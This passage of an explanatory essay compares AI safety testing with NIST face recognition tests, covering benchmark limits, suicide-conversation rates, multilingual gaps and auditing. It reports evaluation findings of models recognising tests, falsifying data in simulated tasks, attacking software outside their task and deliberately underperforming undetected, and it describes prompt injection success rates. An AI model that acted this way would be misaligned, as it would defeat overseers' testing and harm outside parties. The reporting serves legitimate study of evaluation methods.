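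A benchmark's name can hide such gaps. In a 2025 review of 445 language model benchmarks, Andrew Bean and colleagues found that weaknesses in definitions, tasks and scoring often undermined claims based on the results. A test called "reasoning" may cover only one kind of reasoning, and a high score doesn't guarantee success at a related skill. In July 2026, *An Exam for Active Observers* tested six models on visual tasks that require looking repeatedly at different parts of a picture, such as counting tangled loops. Claude Fable 5, which was among the leaders in reasoning and coding, got 3.5% right, and the best model got 10.6%. Three people averaged 96.1%. Newer models have replaced those six, but vision still accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam* four months later.

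Epoch AI has tried six models on its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although two of them top its index of general capability. Models that fall short of that standard might still save a lot of time for an employee who corrects their drafts. Other organisations can run the same kind of trial on their own tasks, and even a small sample can expose a serious weakness. Confirming reliability takes more tasks. By ISO/IEC's rule of thumb, a model that completes 30 tasks without a failure could still fail at about one in ten.

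## Which lessons apply to safety testing, and where does the comparison fail?

Safety tests check whether a model does things it shouldn't, such as encouraging a suicidal user, helping to plan an attack or taking actions that nobody authorised. Most published results come from the developers themselves, in reports called system cards that accompany new models. People can misread these results in some of the same ways as face recognition scores.

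### A million people a week

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025) reported that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people.

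OpenAI also reported that its newest model replied appropriately in 91% of a set of difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to produce bad replies, and it warns that the error rates don't represent normal use. Taking the remaining 9% of 1.2 million would therefore be the wrong way to estimate how many people got a bad reply each week, and the result, 108,000, is presumably much too high. OpenAI said that the rate in normal use had fallen by about 65%, but it didn't give the rate itself.

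Even a very low rate would affect many people:

| Share of these users who get a bad reply | People affected each week |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 12,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,200 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 120 |

The 1.2 million figure is also uncertain. Software has to find these conversations, and because they are rare, false alarms can outnumber real cases, as they did with early street cameras. If the software wrongly flagged one user in 1,000 and OpenAI counted everyone flagged, two-thirds of the 0.15% would be false alarms.

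The number of attempts an attacker gets also matters. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives two figures for prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a web page or email to take control of an AI agent. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of the time. The security company Gray Swan estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed 8.5% of the time. Fifteen independent attempts at OpenAI's rate would succeed only about 3% of the time (1 − 0.9979^15), so Gray Swan's attacks were probably also harder to resist. In Gray Swan's test, attacks on the older GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 27% of the time, so Astra is a large improvement.

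### A worse score with no more bad replies

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports newer results, from August 2026. Software played a distressed user over a long conversation, and OpenAI counted the share of the model's replies that broke its rules:

| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.4% | 3.5% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 1.9% | 1.2% | 14.8% |
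| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 0.9% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 1.9% | 3.9% | 9.9% |

Bad replies about self-harm tripled between June and August, a statistically significant increase. OpenAI released the model anyway because its online experiments had shown no increase. It said it would investigate why the results differed. In September, it reported that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all three subjects.

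The 9.9% and the 9% of October 2025 come from different conversations that were scored differently, and OpenAI warns against comparing scores from different system cards. The two figures therefore don't show that OpenAI made no progress after October 2025.

OpenAI's researchers found that difficult test prompts are a poor guide to how a model's behaviour will change in normal use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues looked at types of bad behaviour whose frequency rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after a new model's release. The difficult prompts in OpenAI's system cards had correctly predicted the direction of the change in 7 of 13 cases, about as often as a coin toss would. When the researchers instead replayed recent real conversations and had the new model write the next reply, they predicted the direction correctly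 in 12 of the 13.

Thirteen cases are a small sample, and replaying conversations can't replace the difficult prompts, which are also meant to find serious failures that are rare in normal use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says replaying can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure at that rate would happen 5,000 times a day in a service that handled a billion messages a day. The replays also underestimated one behaviour by a factor of 21.

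### Swahili, Bengali and English

An average over all languages can hide a weakness in one of them. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested models with 315 dangerous requests in ten languages, repeating each one ten times. OpenAI's models often gave the most unsafe answers in Swahili or Javanese, as earlier research would suggest. But 22 of the 61 configurations tested were least safe in English. xAI's Grok answered 22.0% of the English requests unsafely and 12.3% of the Bengali ones. If a report averaged Grok's results with those of OpenAI's models, the two patterns could partly cancel out.

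The 22 results are not independent, because sixteen are from Grok and many are from the same model with a different randomness setting. But the pattern appeared again with another set of requests, this time in some of OpenAI's models as well.

A model may do badly in a language because of its training, or because somebody translated the request badly. To separate such causes, Zhang and colleagues borrow a formula from the design of school exams:

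P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

Here σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. The model's general safety is θ, and δ adjusts it for the language. Difficulty is split into β for the request in English, γ for the language overall, and τ for that request in that language. α measures how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones. High values of τ helped Zhang and colleagues find some severe mistranslations, the equivalent of wrong labels in a face dataset.

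The gap may be closing in the leading models. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeated the test with 13 recent models. It reports a gap of at most one percentage point for frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but it also lists Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 2.8 points. Mistral Large 3 had a gap of 8.8 points. These figures compare groups of languages, and English is in the same group as Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese, so they could still hide a weakness in English alone.

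*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) found that safety verdicts on the same prompt agreed across 12 South Asian languages only 12.8% of the time, a much more alarming figure. If that means agreement in all 12, it sounds worse than it is, because each language would need to depart from the usual verdict only about one time in six to produce it (0.84^12 ≈ 0.12). A Tamil speaker would learn more from the rate of unsafe answers that the model they use gives in Tamil.

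### The twentieth reply

Many safety tests score a single reply, but people may talk to a chatbot for hours. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A model might respond well when somebody first mentions suicide but give a harmful answer many messages later.

The August test addressed this by scoring every reply in a long conversation. But a rate per reply understates the risk per conversation. If 3.3% of replies are bad and the errors are independent, about half of conversations with twenty replies contain at least one. If 9.9% are bad, about 88% do. Bad replies probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower both figures. The test conversations were also deliberately difficult.

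Danger signs can also be spread over separate conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes that record such signs for use in later conversations. It reports that safe responses improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm that spanned several conversations, but it doesn't give the rates before or after. Increases from 2% to 2.8% and from 70% to 97% would both be about 39%.

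### Eight states sue OpenAI

Harm that tests miss may come to light in court, as it did with wrongful arrests. The attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main charge as unfounded claims of safety, especially those made to parents. The states allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. Florida made similar claims in June, and private plaintiffs have filed many more.

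OpenAI responded that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the allegations may predate August, when OpenAI introduced a version for teenagers. The states doubt that the current version is any safer, and Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, found that some of the protections didn't work as intended.

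No court has yet tested the allegations, and a list of lawsuits can't show how often ChatGPT causes harm. Some of the million or more people at risk each week will harm themselves whatever ChatGPT says, and it may persuade others to get help. But the problem is easier to study than with police searches, because OpenAI has the conversations. It could have clinicians grade a random sample from normal use and publish the share of harmful replies. This wouldn't show what people did afterwards, but it would provide a rate that neither the lawsuits nor the system cards give.

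### A test the model can recognise

A language model can sometimes detect that it is being tested and may then behave differently, whereas a face recognition algorithm does the same arithmetic on a photograph whether NIST or a police force supplied it.

OpenAI had GPT-5.2 classify conversations as tests or real use. The model labeled almost 100% of traditional tests, such as coding benchmarks, as tests, but only 5.1% of tests made from replayed conversations. It also labeled 5.4% of real conversations as tests.

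Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had three days to examine GPT-6 Astra before its release. At the highest effort setting, Astra's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 50.6% of samples. In one simulated task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo said that such low rates were not substantial evidence either way, because Astra often recognised the tests and Apollo had little time. OpenAI writes that tests in which a model reasons about how it will be graded can be treated like contaminated ones.

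These rates cover only what the model writes down. It may recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention a test without changing its behaviour. In a replay of 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI staff, monitoring software flagged seriously unauthorised behaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags. Astra's better record on these tasks is therefore unlikely to come mainly from recognising tests and saying so.

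A model that recognises a test can also look worse than it is. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges. In 60 of 499 samples, Astra attacked external software projects that were not part of the task. It often considered that the setting might be fake. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that the setting was fake, the result is much weaker evidence that it would attack real projects. AISI was still investigating when OpenAI published the system card.

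### Clinicians who disagree

Two photographs either show the same person or they don't, but whether a reply to a distressed person is safe can be a matter of opinion, even among experts. The clinicians who graded ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Suppose every reply had a correct grade and each clinician found it independently with probability *p*. Two clinicians would agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², so 74% agreement would mean that each was right about 85% of the time. The 91% score from October 2025 measures how well the replies fitted OpenAI's own rules, as its grading software applied them, so another organisation's rules could give the same replies a different score.

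People agree more about requests that are plainly dangerous. In the study of ten languages, two human graders each agreed with the grading software on more than 93% of answers. But Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, found that graders sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. In some languages, the models also gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions. Such answers are hard to grade as simply safe or unsafe.

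A safety score also needs to be reported with the rate at which the model refuses harmless requests, because a model that refused every request would never give a dangerous answer. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri found models that refused harmless requests and others that let unsafe ones through. A system card should report both errors for the same version of the model, as OpenAI does in a chart for Astra.

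### When a low score is the costly mistake

Face recognition suppliers want high scores, so NIST can rely on them to submit their best work. In tests of dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computers or helping to make a biological weapon, a low score is reassuring. A tester who gives the model poor tools or too little time may wrongly conclude that it is harmless. The developer may have little reason to push for the model's best performance, because a high score could mean having to add safeguards or delay a release.

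How testers elicit a model's behavior matters more in safety testing than in an ordinary benchmark. OpenAI tests capabilities at the maximum effort setting to find the upper limit of what a model can do, and tests safety at the lowest setting because most people use that one. Both choices are reasonable, but the safety scores don't apply to customers who choose the maximum setting.

A run of failures is also weak evidence that a model can't do something. By ISO/IEC's rule of thumb, a model that fails all 30 attempts at a dangerous task could still succeed one time in ten. At that rate, someone who tried 30 times would have a 96% chance of at least one success.

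A model can also fail on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when tests pushed Astra to underperform deliberately, it could do so without being detected. This doesn't show that Astra underperforms unprompted. Its capability tests did produce an unwelcome result, and OpenAI placed Astra at the "Critical" level of its scale for cybersecurity risk.

### Many jobs and many versions

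A face recognition algorithm compares faces, so NIST can test it on the main kinds of photograph that customers use. But nobody can list everything that people will ask of a general-purpose model, and a good result on one task may not carry over to a similar one. For example, in OpenAI's cybersecurity test, Astra never attacked a decoy system outside its task, while Sol did so 55.4% of the time. In AISI's test, however, Astra went outside its task in 12% of samples. This fell to 2 in 500 when AISI stated the limits more explicitly.

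The problem may be smaller for refusals. Zhang and colleagues found that models that refuse one kind of harmful request generally refuse the others, so a sample of topics may represent the rest fairly well. The results on the second set of requests gave only borderline support for this.

The models also change faster than NIST's four-month schedule allows for. Between May and August 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant twice and then replaced it, and the rate of bad replies about self-harm fell sharply and then rose again. OpenAI also gave the name GPT-5.6 Sol to two different models, one released in July and the other in August, and kept the July version in its coding tool, Codex. A Codex user who looked up the August results would be reading about the wrong model.

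### Who tests, and who can see the results

NIST runs every developer's algorithm on the same undisclosed photographs, repeats the tests and publishes both good and bad results. Safety testing of frontier models is more scattered, and much of it is private.

System cards contain a lot of information, some of it unflattering, but the developer chooses the tests, grades the answers and decides what to compare. Mistakes can go unnoticed at first. For example, OpenAI set up a health benchmark wrongly and corrected Astra's scores 19 days after release.

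Government institutes are more independent, but they don't always publish results that allow products to be compared. In the study by Vij and colleagues, nine governments and public bodies jointly tested two open-weight models, which anyone can download. The report names both models but doesn't show which results belong to which, because its main purpose was to improve testing methods. The UK AI Security Institute describes a later exercise by the same group of governments and public bodies on testing AI agents.

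The U.S. government can affect a release without publishing any results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) says the company limited the model to a small group of partners in June at the government's request. NIST's face recognition tests never held back a product like this. But outsiders couldn't judge whether the government's request was justified. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reports that the administration was still refusing in November to release information about its testing framework.

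Outside auditors should soon have a larger role. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may have to choose auditors before they know what the auditors will check. The commitments are voluntary. The usefulness of the audits will depend largely on how much time the auditors get and whether they can publish findings that a company dislikes.

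The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is also voluntary but more detailed. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to use independent evaluators for their riskiest models, with some exceptions, and to put enough effort into elicitation. They also agree to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, within ten days if they suspect a model contributed to a death.

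American state laws on AI incident reporting focus on larger disasters. California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act gives them 72 hours. California's definition covers catastrophic harm and loss of control over a model, so a harmful reply to one suicidal user would probably fall outside it. Nobody required American police forces to report false matches, so the public count of wrongful arrests depends heavily on lawsuits. Compulsory reports would give a better count of AI incidents, but regulators would also need to know how many people used the model, and for what.

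### Should there be a NIST test for AI safety?

The case for a similar programme in safety testing is that NIST's tests have been useful in face recognition. NIST repeated an old test exactly and showed that algorithms had improved between 2013 and 2018. The Federal Trade Commission cited NIST's tables when it challenged IntelliVision's advertising. The states now suing OpenAI have no equivalent table for checking its safety claims against its competitors'.

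The practical obstacles are considerable. Testers would have to send their sealed questions to the companies' computers. Open-weight models avoid this problem, and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has already published tests of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Models may also easily recognise a fixed set of questions as a test. Replaying real conversations would help, but the companies hold most of them. When OpenAI's researchers instead used 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, their estimates were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for the company's own recent data. The WildChat estimates are still accurate enough to be useful to an outside tester.

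A public ranking could also do harm. Developers might train models to refuse too much, or to do better on the test without improving elsewhere. Criminals could use detailed results on dangerous capabilities to choose a model.

These objections apply much less to some tests than to others. A public programme could start by measuring how often models refuse plainly dangerous requests in many languages, and report this alongside how often they refuse harmless ones. Graders largely agree about such answers, and testers can repeat the test whenever a model changes. Tests for deception and dangerous capabilities are less suited to a fixed public ranking, because testers have to adapt them to each model and may need to keep some results confidential. Giving institutes and auditors more than three days for these tests would help more than a ranking.
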